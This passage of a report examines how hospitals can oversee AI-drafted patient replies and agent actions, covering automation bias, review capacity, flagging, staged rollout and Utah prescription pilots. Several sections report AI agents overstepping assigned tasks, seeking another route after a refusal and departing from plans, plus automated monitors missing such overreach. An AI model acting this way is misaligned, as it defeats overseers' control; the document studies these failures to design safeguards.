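The best-tested remedy is showing doctors a cue about how far to trust a recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. As in the researchers' earlier trial, the doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

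The physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be trivial or large. Since the same physicians received both prompts, the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the coloured lights.

The lights are a second automated check, so they can direct a doctor's attention only to errors that the rating models detect. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail the same questions, so the three rating models may miss the same errors. If all three overlook a patient's chest pain, a green light might make the doctor read less carefully than with no light. A hospital that adopts such lights should include planted errors with green lights in its trials and report the catch rate for those separately.

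Another option is to have clinicians make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues compared physicians who diagnosed each photograph first with physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first. The researchers counted a physician as deferential if the physician was right only on cases where the AI was right. When the AI's suggestion came first with a written explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than when physicians diagnosed first.

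That result is tentative because the 153 physicians were spread over eight versions of the experiment, or about 19 per version, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. Each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions. The order also made no difference to the physicians' final accuracy. Still, a hospital could try the remedy with little effort. The portal could show the clinician the patient's message alone, with the question "Does this need same-day care?", before revealing the draft. The clinician would then look for an emergency before the draft could influence the answer. The hospital could test the question by using it for a random half of the drafts in its next trial with planted errors.

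Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a similar step for high-stakes decisions, in which reviewers justify the decision in their own words. They also cite studies in which AI explanations did not reliably reduce overreliance. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least when it came with a written explanation, although the difference could be due to chance. A paragraph of reasoning beside each draft may therefore not help a hospital's clinicians find errors.

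The system can show reviewers what the AI output might have omitted. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats confabulation as unavoidable and describes a tool that points out omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony. In the portal, a similar tool could list each symptom in the patient's message and mark the ones that the draft doesn't address. The clinician could then see what to check, at least for symptoms the tool recognises.

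Such tools also produce false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors overall, but only about half of the wrong page references. Its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. A quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. That share should be much lower in ordinary briefs, so a larger proportion of the warnings would be false, and lawyers might start to ignore them.

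Training is the most common remedy, but less evidence supports it. The physicians in both of Qazi and colleagues' trials had learned about the limits of language models, and those in the first trial still did worse when the advice was wrong. Without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether the training helped at all.

### The dispute over whether review can work

Some critics think that better prompts and screens don't address the underlying problem. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that organisations now give to general-purpose AI. They argue that a police analyst can find an error in an AI analysis of a case file only by knowing what the correct analysis would be. Analysts who don't already know that have to read the file and redo the analysis, while those who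 do don't need the AI. On this argument, organisations can save time only by relaxing the review. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have established how it behaves in police work.

Naito reaches a similar conclusion from arithmetic. Review is substantive only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. The hospital has 10,000 drafts a month. At two minutes each, it needs 333 hours of review. If ten clinicians can each spare 35 hours, C is 350 hours and the condition holds, but only just. If the number of messages grew by 30% a year, the clinicians would run out of time in a little over two months. Doubling their hours would postpone that by only 2.6 years, because growth compounds. After that, the hospital would have to leave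 some drafts unread or read all of them faster.

Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. The model is theoretical and uses assumed values, and it applies to institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and courts. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, whose caseload the institution controls. A patient portal falls between these cases because the hospital knows how many patients it has, but they may write more often once replies arrive within minutes.

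Both arguments are right that review time must be subtracted from the promised saving, but they don't show that nothing will be left. Relins and Birks's argument is weaker for short documents whose faults are quick to check, such as a wrong dose in a patient letter. In the Seoul study, the median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, and the edited notes were better than the handwritten ones. The physicians had just written up the same cases, which probably accounts for part of that saving.

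If writing a portal reply by hand takes four minutes and checking a draft properly takes three and a half, reviewing every draft properly would save only 83 of the 667 hours that the hospital now spends. If 3,000 of the messages concern symptoms or medicines, the hospital could give those the full check, spend one minute on each of the others and save 375 hours. It could plant errors in drafts to test whether the shorter check is good enough. Critics would reply that somebody has to sort the messages correctly first, and that if the sorter missed a symptom mentioned in a message about parking, the draft reply would get only the one-minute check.

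It is unclear how much work AI drafts save. A Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with what physicians had written in 146,000 conversations with patients. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that such drafts often create more editing work than they save. But the team inferred the editing work from differences between the texts, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) lists the time doctors spend editing as a subject for future research. In the New York study, the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received an answer, which gave staff more to read.

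A hospital can answer this question for its own portal by measuring, in the same trial, how many planted errors clinicians catch and how long they spend on each draft. If clinicians catch 80% of the emergencies that AI drafts miss when they spend three and a half minutes on each draft, the hospital can't use that catch rate to justify a rota that allows one minute per draft.

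## Deciding which outputs people review, and how

The hospital has 10,000 drafts a month and few clinicians to spare, so it has to decide which drafts clinicians read, how closely, and whether before or after the patient receives the reply.

### Five forms of review

| Form of review | What it can do | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output, before release | Stop any error | Reviewers spend less time on each output as volume grows | High tier, such as replies about symptoms or medicines |
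| Flagged outputs, before release | Concentrate time on the drafts most likely to be wrong | Errors without a flag go out unread | Medium tier, such as replies about appointment times |
| Random sample | Estimate how many errors get through | Stops very few of them | Medium tier, alongside flags |
| Two readers | Stop some errors that one reader overlooks | Doubles the cost, and both may overlook the same errors | The most severe hazards in the high tier |
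| After release | Let staff correct a mistake without delaying every reply | The harm may already have happened | Low tier, and other outputs that staff can correct in time |

Reading a random sample is a poor way to catch faulty drafts. If clinicians read 1,250 of the 10,000 drafts at random, they would see only about 62 of the 500 faulty ones. If the hospital relies on flags, it still needs a sample, because otherwise it learns nothing about the unflagged drafts.

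Reviewing replies after they are sent works when staff can correct a mistake before it matters. A nurse who reads yesterday's replies can phone a patient who was given the wrong time for next week's appointment, but would be too late for a patient with chest pain whom the system told to wait.

Reviewing flagged outputs requires deciding what triggers a flag. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a detailed design for a system that writes medication instructions for people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. The system holds back an instruction until a person approves it if the text is too hard to read, the dose or timing contradicts the medication record, or a safety warning is missing. Supervisors watch for patterns, such as reviewers repeatedly overriding the same kind of instruction. The automated scores are used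 to prompt closer review, not to decide whether an instruction is acceptable. Jerry and colleagues have built the design but have not reported any tests with users.

### Two ways to spend 83 hours

Suppose the hospital's clinicians have 83 hours a month to read drafts. They could skim all 10,000, or they could read only the drafts that an automated check flags. The check flags 60% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones.

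| | Skim every draft | Read flagged drafts carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts read | 10,000 | 1,250 (300 bad, 950 good) |
| Time per draft | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Total time | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| Catch rate for the drafts read | One third | 80% |
| Errors caught | 167 | 240 |
| Errors that reach patients | 333 | 260 (60 flagged, 200 unflagged) |

Reading the flagged drafts carefully would catch more errors here than skimming the unflagged ones as well, because the flagged drafts contain so many of the errors. A 30-second look at each of the 1,250 flagged drafts would take about 10 hours and catch 100 errors. Clinicians would catch another 140 if they spent the other 73 hours reading the same drafts more carefully, but only 67 if they skimmed the unflagged drafts instead.

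The result depends heavily on the 80% catch rate. Clinicians have to catch at least 167 of the 300 flagged errors, or about 56%, to do as well as they would by skimming everything. They may well fall short, since catch rates in experiments have ranged from 25% to 83%. If clinicians reading carefully caught only 40%, the rate in the hospital's trial for omitted emergency warnings, 380 errors would get through.

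The automated check also has to flag at least about 42% of the bad drafts. Otherwise, reading 1,250 flagged drafts at an 80% catch rate would be no better than skimming. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a check can do that well by looking for signs of uncertainty. It tested ways of choosing which 20% of a model's answers to financial questions people should review. Methods that used only the model's output selected 7% to 25% of the confident wrong answers, while random choice would select 20%. Methods that examined the model's internal state selected 26% to 40%, but a hospital that rents its model usually can't see that state. These figures cover only confident errors, which are the hardest to flag this way. A check that compares each dose with the prescription doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

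The hospital can measure what its check misses by having clinicians read 300 unflagged drafts a month. If the check works as expected, about seven will be faulty, and clinicians will catch five or six. If they start finding 15, either the check has got worse or patients have begun to ask about something new.

### A separate rule for severe cases

The totals also count a missed emergency the same as any other error. Suppose that 10 of the 500 faulty drafts miss an emergency, and that the check flags only three of them because the other seven contain nothing false. Skimming every draft would catch 3.3 of the 10 on average. Carefully reading only the flagged drafts would catch 2.4, even though it would stop 73 more errors overall.

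The high tier avoids this by requiring a clinician to approve every reply about symptoms or medicines, whether or not the check flags it. If 3,000 of the 10,000 messages fall into that tier, reviewing the replies at four minutes each takes 200 hours. Reviewing flagged drafts among the other 7,000 takes another 58 hours. If errors are spread evenly, 212 reach patients, 182 of them in the lower-risk messages.

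This arrangement takes 258 hours instead of 83. A careful review takes four minutes, the same time a clinician was assumed to need to write a reply by hand, so the system saves no time on the 3,000 high-risk messages. The hospital should use the system for those messages only if carefully reviewed drafts are better than the replies clinicians write alone. The system still saves about 408 hours on the other 7,000 messages.

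### When a review is worth its cost

A reviewer should read an output when

chance of error × catch rate × loss averted > cost of review

The loss averted is the harm the review prevents. Catching a wrong dose in a draft averts less loss if a pharmacist would have noticed the error anyway.

Suppose a clinician's time costs $120 an hour, so that a four-minute review costs $8. A flagged draft has a 24% chance of being faulty, and the clinician catches 80% of faults. Reviewing it is worthwhile if the average fault would do more than $42 of harm (8 / (0.24 × 0.8)). An unflagged draft has a 2.3% chance of being faulty, so the average fault would have to do more than about $440 of harm to justify a review.

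The rule can justify reading drafts that are very unlikely to be wrong. If two of the 3,000 replies about symptoms or medicines miss an emergency, reading all 3,000 costs $24,000 and prevents 1.6 of those misses on average, or $15,000 per miss prevented. To use the rule, the hospital only has to agree on whether preventing a missed emergency is worth more than $15,000.

The value of a check also depends on how common errors are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, concludes that checking with a language model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where people filter out the false alarms afterwards. In the hospital's case, 24% of flags are correct when 5% of drafts are faulty. If the drafts improved until only 1% were faulty, the same check would flag 1,050 drafts, of which 60 would be faulty. Clinicians would then spend 70 hours to catch 48 errors.

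Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a related formula in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They multiply the chance of error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divide by the effort of review. Their test used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed time to review 20% of them. Ranking by chance of error alone selected about as many wrong answers as the full formula, but only about 43 of those could be corrected from the evidence supplied, compared with about 102 under the full formula.

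No people took part in the test, and the researchers chose the scores for impact and ease of repair themselves. Their formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of those were hard to fix. That would be a poor result for a hospital, because a clinician can protect a patient by rejecting a draft, even if it takes a phone call to find out what the reply should say. The hospital should therefore use the catch rate, which counts rejections, instead of ease of repair.

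None of these formulas accounts for how one review affects the next. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions by a coding agent and then becomes steadily less reliable. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though the rest ran without review. This result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, so a hospital can learn little from the size of the effect. But if clinicians do tire, each unnecessary review takes up their time and also makes them less reliable in later reviews.

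### Why a second reader adds less than expected

Suppose two clinicians read the 300 faulty drafts that the check flags, and each catches 80%. One clinician alone would miss 60 of them. Multiplying the miss rates (20% × 20%) suggests that only 12 would get past both.

That calculation assumes that the second clinician is as likely to catch the errors the first one missed as any others. But some errors are harder to catch. Suppose 240 of the errors are easy, and each clinician catches 95% of them, while 60 are hard, and each clinician catches 20% of them. Each clinician still catches 80% of errors overall, but together they miss about 39. The second clinician therefore catches about 21 errors that the first one missed, instead of 48, for the same cost.

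A second reader is more useful if they look for different things from the first. For example, a pharmacist could check only the doses, while a triage nurse reads only the patient's message and decides whether it is urgent. Neither should see the other's verdict first, since a reader who knows a colleague has approved a draft may look less closely.

The second reader could also be an AI system. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how well such systems find errors by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors were false statements and others were deletions. The best system, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

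Running the same model three times did not find additional errors, but combining different systems did. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught only 57 errors by itself but found more of the errors the best model had missed than any other system did. A hospital choosing an AI reader should therefore test which errors it catches that the existing check misses, and give that result more weight than its overall score.

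The systems still missed many of the same errors. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed about one error in 6,500. Instead, all 11 missed seven errors in 100, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing.

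An AI reader on the portal could compare the draft with the patient's message, an advantage over these systems, which never saw the original papers. But Litvak cites an earlier benchmark in which models were bad at finding deleted passages even when given both versions. The hospital should test its AI reader on drafts that omit an emergency warning before relying on it to catch that omission.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have identified real faults, but somebody would have to read them all to find out. Litvak used a language model to classify which comments matched the planted errors, and checked only some of the results.

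### What reviewers need

Reviewers need to know enough to write a good reply without the draft. A receptionist can check an appointment time, but a reply about blood-pressure drugs needs a reviewer who understands them. Clinicians who only edit drafts may lose some of that skill, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The portal could send each clinician a few messages a week with no draft. This would also give the hospital current figures for how long staff take to reply without AI and how many errors they make.

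If clinicians use the portal to judge how urgent a message is before they see the draft, the portal should save their judgments so that the hospital can later compare them with the final replies. The screen can then show the draft beside the relevant part of the patient's record and the documents the system used.

The rota needs to allow for pauses and interruptions. At four minutes per draft, a clinician could in theory review 15 an hour, but 12 is more realistic. The 1,250 flagged drafts therefore need about 104 hours on the rota, rather than 83. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks.

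Reviewers also need real authority to reject a draft. A clinician who rejects one may have to write a new reply while the queue grows, whereas approving it is much quicker. If managers set a target for replies per hour, they penalise the clinicians who find the most errors. Mitchell and colleagues advise organisations to remove such targets and to choose reviewers who do not benefit from approvals. For example, the manager who promised the time savings should not decide how many rejections are acceptable.

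The hospital can monitor how long clinicians spend on each draft and how often they approve one. If the time falls while the approval rate stays the same, they may have started to skim. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measure, for example by leaving a draft open while they do something else. Planted errors are harder to game. When a clinician misses one, the hospital can offer a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured how much any of these steps would raise the catch rate.

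### Counting the time spent on edits

Clinicians also edit drafts that contain no consequential error. The Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient conversations estimated how much editing AI drafts need, but it tested far fewer than 146,000 drafts.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used 144,000 of the conversations to train models and evaluated drafts on three test sets totalling 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. A language model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have added or removed.

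By this measure, the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%, slightly more than the 24% reduction from using one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in different ways, and many would probably send a sound draft even if they would have written it differently. The measure may therefore overstate how much editing is necessary.

The study's findings on what the drafts left out are more worrying. Three small models, used without special prompts or training, included questions about symptoms in 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians. They included a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who felt constantly sick. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she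 could be pregnant. A reviewer who only polished the draft's wording could easily overlook the missing question.

Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that clinicians would have to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially from it. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) notes that the data came from a single rural health system and that the announcement gave no measurements of clinicians' time.

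Editing time can change how forms of review compare. Suppose clinicians take three minutes to correct each error they catch, and also improve the style of 40% of the sound drafts they read, taking one minute per draft.

| | Skim every draft | Read flagged drafts carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| Correcting errors | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Improving the style of sound drafts | 63 hours | 6 hours |
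| Total | 155 hours | 102 hours |

Skimming now takes about 50 hours more, almost all of it spent on drafts that were safe to send. Some of the edits to those drafts may make patients feel better treated. The hospital could get the same benefit with less work by changing the system prompt when clinicians keep making the same edit.

### Approving an agent's actions

If the hospital later lets the system book appointments and renew prescriptions, staff will have to approve actions as well as text. People soon stop paying attention if they have to approve every step an agent takes.

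Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of commands blocked to 89.6%.

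Anthropic used these results to justify asking its customers for fewer approvals. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, which could mean that most are safe. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. A hospital could therefore ask staff to approve one plan for the whole task instead of 20 separate steps. The agent may depart from its plan, however, so any step that staff can't undo still needs its own approval.

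People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve or reject every action let 40% of these through. Those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action let 60% through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two thirds of the resulting requests.

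Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. For example, most participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But an "ask" rule postpones the decision until someone is busy. The "never" rules in Yan's study blocked every action they covered, so the hospital should decide in advance which actions to forbid rather than leave staff to refuse them one at a time.

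For the remaining actions, the need for review depends mainly on whether staff can undo them. IMDA's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division for software. The agent can read files freely and edit files inside its project, because developers can restore earlier versions. An automated check examines most other actions, including those that could delete data, send it outside the organisation or affect other people's work.

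A hospital can't copy that division exactly. Reading a file changes nothing on a computer, but staff can't undo the disclosure if the agent opens the wrong patient's record. The portal's rules might look like this.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a free appointment slot | Yes, by releasing it | Runs without approval; staff check a sample later |
| Move an existing appointment | Only until another patient takes the old slot | Clinic staff approve |
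| Send a prescription renewal to the pharmacy | Only until the patient takes the medicine | Clinician approves |
| Send a patient's record to another organisation | No | Clinician approves after seeing the recipient and the contents |
| Open the record of a patient unconnected with the task | No | Blocked |

The hospital can also make more actions reversible. The portal could wait ten minutes before sending a message, so that staff can stop it, and hold cancelled appointments for an hour, so that staff can restore them. Either measure helps only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in that time.

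Asking staff to review only irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of requests they receive. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, according to the software company Cosmic. At that rate, staff would review eight of every 1,000 actions. Half of the actions in that research were in software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions in a hospital may well be higher.

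Each request also has to show what will happen if the person agrees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on their files. Even a clear description of one action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge the action may be elsewhere. For example, an agent might export a list of diabetic patients and then ask to email a supplier. Both actions may be routine, but the supplier should not receive that list. The request should therefore show what is attached and where it came from.

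*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action. It warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing deadlines, so a system that uses those approvals to decide when to ask less often could be learning from careless decisions. Agents also look for another way to do a task after a refusal. If a clinician refuses to let the agent send a prescription renewal to the pharmacy, the refusal should cover every way of sending it, so that the agent can't email the pharmacist instead.

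Staff sometimes need to change an action that an AI agent proposes, not just approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's agent platform offers both confirmation and "return of control", which lets a person change the details or add information before the action runs. A clinician could use return of control to correct the quantity on a prescription renewal without making the agent start again.

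An automated check can examine the actions that nobody has time to approve, but it is a weaker safeguard for the few serious ones. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In the missed cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. For a prescription renewal, the hospital should use both an automated check and a clinician's review, and the clinician should decide before seeing the check's result.

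## The release decision, staged rollout and repeat testing

The hospital now has an assessment of its portal, test scores for the drafts and a catch rate for the clinicians who review them. Different teams produced these results, perhaps on different versions of the system. Before anyone decides whether to release the system, someone has to check that the results all apply to the same version and put them in one document, the release file.

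### What the release file contains

With the results of the hospital's invented tests, the file might look like this.

| Part of the file | Entry for the portal |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafts replies in English to adults who write about their own appointments, test results or prescriptions |
| Version tested | Model, hosting service, settings, system prompt, document collection and filters, each with a date |
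| Test results | Missed emergency: 0 of 300, so at most 0.99%. Wrong medication instruction: 3 of 600, so up to 1.5%. Privacy leak: 0 of 200 attempts, so up to 1.5% |
| Clinicians' catch rate | Omitted emergency warnings: 8 of 20 (22% to 61%). Wrong doses: 19 of 20 (76% to 99%). Privacy leaks: not measured |
| Open faults | The tests don't show that wrong medication instructions or privacy leaks stay below their 1% limits |
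| Residual risk | Missed emergencies: up to 0.39 a month. Wrong medication instructions: up to about 7 a month, if 2,000 replies concern medicines |
| Accepted by | Names of the clinical safety officer and the medical director, with the date |

The residual risk figures use the pessimistic end of each range. For wrong medication instructions, the best estimate is 2,000 × 0.5% × 5% = 0.5 a month, or one every two months, while the worst case is about seven a month. Because this gap is so wide, the medical director should ask for more testing before debating whether the risk is acceptable. Nobody has tested whether clinicians notice another patient's details in a draft, so the hospital should assume for now that review stops none of those leaks.

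NIST suggests that an organisation's inventory of AI systems list each system's known faults, the people who oversee it and the version of the underlying model. It also suggests keeping a history of tests. If a patient receives a wrong dose in March after the system handles a message, investigators can then check whether the previous autumn's tests included a similar message and which version of the system they covered.

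The hospital can release the system in parts. The missing privacy evidence holds up every part, because any draft could contain another patient's details. If the testers commit in advance to a fresh run of 300 attempts and none succeeds, the hospital could start releasing replies about appointments. It could keep back replies about medicines until the developers have fixed the fault and a new test has confirmed the fix.

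### Who decides, and who can stop the system

NIST gives no numbers for its "go" or "no-go" thresholds and doesn't say who should decide. It suggests involving senior leaders, lawyers, compliance staff and internal evaluators in oversight, from defining the problem to retiring the system. It also recommends independent evaluation.

The people who built the portal should not be its only judges, because they have a launch date to meet and can keep adjusting the system until it passes. Even honest developers tend to overlook the same messages when they write tests as they did when they wrote the system prompt. They know the system best, so they should present the file and answer questions about it, but someone else should choose the final test messages and accept the risk. A small clinic without a testing team could ask a clinician from another practice to mark the final set.

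The hospital also has to decide who has stop authority, the power to take the system out of use at once without first persuading people who want to keep it running. Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. A nurse who sees two dangerous replies in one night shift should be able to pause the portal, but only the people who signed the release file should be able to switch it back on. A needless pause means some hours of manual work, which is far less serious than another dangerous reply.

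NIST recommends a plan for halting a dangerous system, protocols for deactivating it, and protection for whistleblowers who report a danger to the public. Before retiring a system, an organisation should check which other systems depend on it and what will happen to the data.

A plan to halt the portal also needs people who can take over its work. The hospital's clinicians spend 667 hours a month answering messages by hand. If managers reassign them once the system is running, nobody will be free to answer 10,000 messages a month when it stops, and managers will hesitate to stop it. The hospital should keep an emergency rota and a standard notice that tells patients whom to phone, and practise using both.

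### Four stages of rollout

A staged rollout exposes few patients to the system while the evidence is thin. The portal could go through four stages.

| Stage | What happens to the drafts | Move forward when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system drafts a reply to every message, but the clinicians who answer patients can't see it | Error rates on live messages are within the limits set for the tests | Drafts fail on kinds of message that the test set lacked |
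| Staff only | Clinicians see every draft, then approve, change or reject it | Catch rates and review times hold up in ordinary work | Clinicians start approving faster and catching less |
| Small share | For 5% of patients, replies about appointments go out without approval unless a check flags them; staff read them all within a day | At least 300 replies contain no severe fault | One severe fault occurs |
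| Wider use | The share rises to 25% and then to all patients; staff read a monthly sample of 300 unflagged replies | Already at the last stage | One severe fault occurs, or staff find 11 or more faulty replies in the sample |

Replies about symptoms and medicines stay at the second stage for good, because their tier requires a clinician to approve each one.

Silent running shows how the system handles the real mix of messages without affecting anyone's care. A clinician can compare each draft with the reply that staff actually sent, without knowing which is which. The hospital has to settle the privacy question first, because the system opens real patients' records even if nobody reads its drafts. A month of silent running will include at most about 50 emergencies. Even if the drafts miss none of them, the true miss rate could be as high as 5.8%, so this stage can't replace the test on 300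 emergencies.

In the third stage, the hospital should pick the patients at random, because a clinic that volunteered might have the most enthusiastic staff and the simplest messages. About 7,000 messages a month are lower-risk, so a 5% share is about 350, of which roughly 306 would go out unflagged. If none of these contains a severe fault, the hospital can conclude after one month that fewer than 1% do. Showing that fewer than 0.1% do would take almost ten months at this share but only two months at 25%. A larger share produces evidence sooner but exposes more patients to any undiscovered fault.

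The trigger of 11 faulty replies is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting a real rise quickly. Staff would normally find five or six of the roughly seven faulty replies in the monthly sample, and the number found would reach 11 by chance about once in three years. If the error rate doubled, it would have a 54% chance of reaching 11 in any one month and a 79% chance within two. A trigger of 15 would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would detect a doubled error rate in only about one month in seven. Normally about 140 of the 6,125 unflagged replies a month (2.3%) are faulty, so each month of delay after the rate doubled would mean about 140 more faulty replies.

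### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is using a staged rollout for an AI system that prescribes medicine. In October 2026, New York-based Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its app to issue initial prescriptions for acne, which the company calls a first in the US. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the one-year pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

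ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a three-stage rollout, based on a blog post by the company, Nolla. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which includes up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

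The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Any change to the safety protocol needs written approval from all parties, including the state's licensing division, so Nolla can't relax its conditions alone after seeing the results. The agreement also states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

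If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%, which still allows for almost 300 such events in every 10,000 patients. With 500 event-free cases, the limit falls to 0.6%. Nolla would need 2,995 event-free cases to show a rate below one in 1,000. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing at least one case among the first 500 patients.

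Even these limits may understate the app's risk. In the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription, so 100 patients without harm are evidence about the app and the physicians together. If the second stage covers patients 101 to 500, only those 400 test what happens when the app prescribes without prior approval, and the limit for them is 0.75%. The limits also hold only if somebody learns of every serious event, including any after the stage ends.

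The agreement target provides different evidence, because a physician can object to a prescription that would have done no harm. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is 2% to 11%. The physicians work independently of each other, but they judge a prescription that the app has already written, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. A single rate can also hide differences in severity, because choosing the weaker of two similar creams and overlooking a pregnancy might each count as one disagreement.

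Review becomes thin in the third stage. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. A 10% sample has an 81% chance of missing both. The physician would then see those cases only if the patient reported a side effect or the app escalated them. Utah has since drafted a law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft counts review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. Only the first of Nolla's three stages includes such a review for every prescription.

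This amount of evidence may be reasonable for acne creams, which seldom cause lasting harm, but it would be far too little for heart drugs. The two review periods, of 100 and 500 patients, therefore suit Nolla's use and should not become a standard for others.

An earlier Utah pilot covers more serious drugs. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That agreement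 rate would fall short of Nolla's 95% target, if the two companies measure agreement in the same way. The figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

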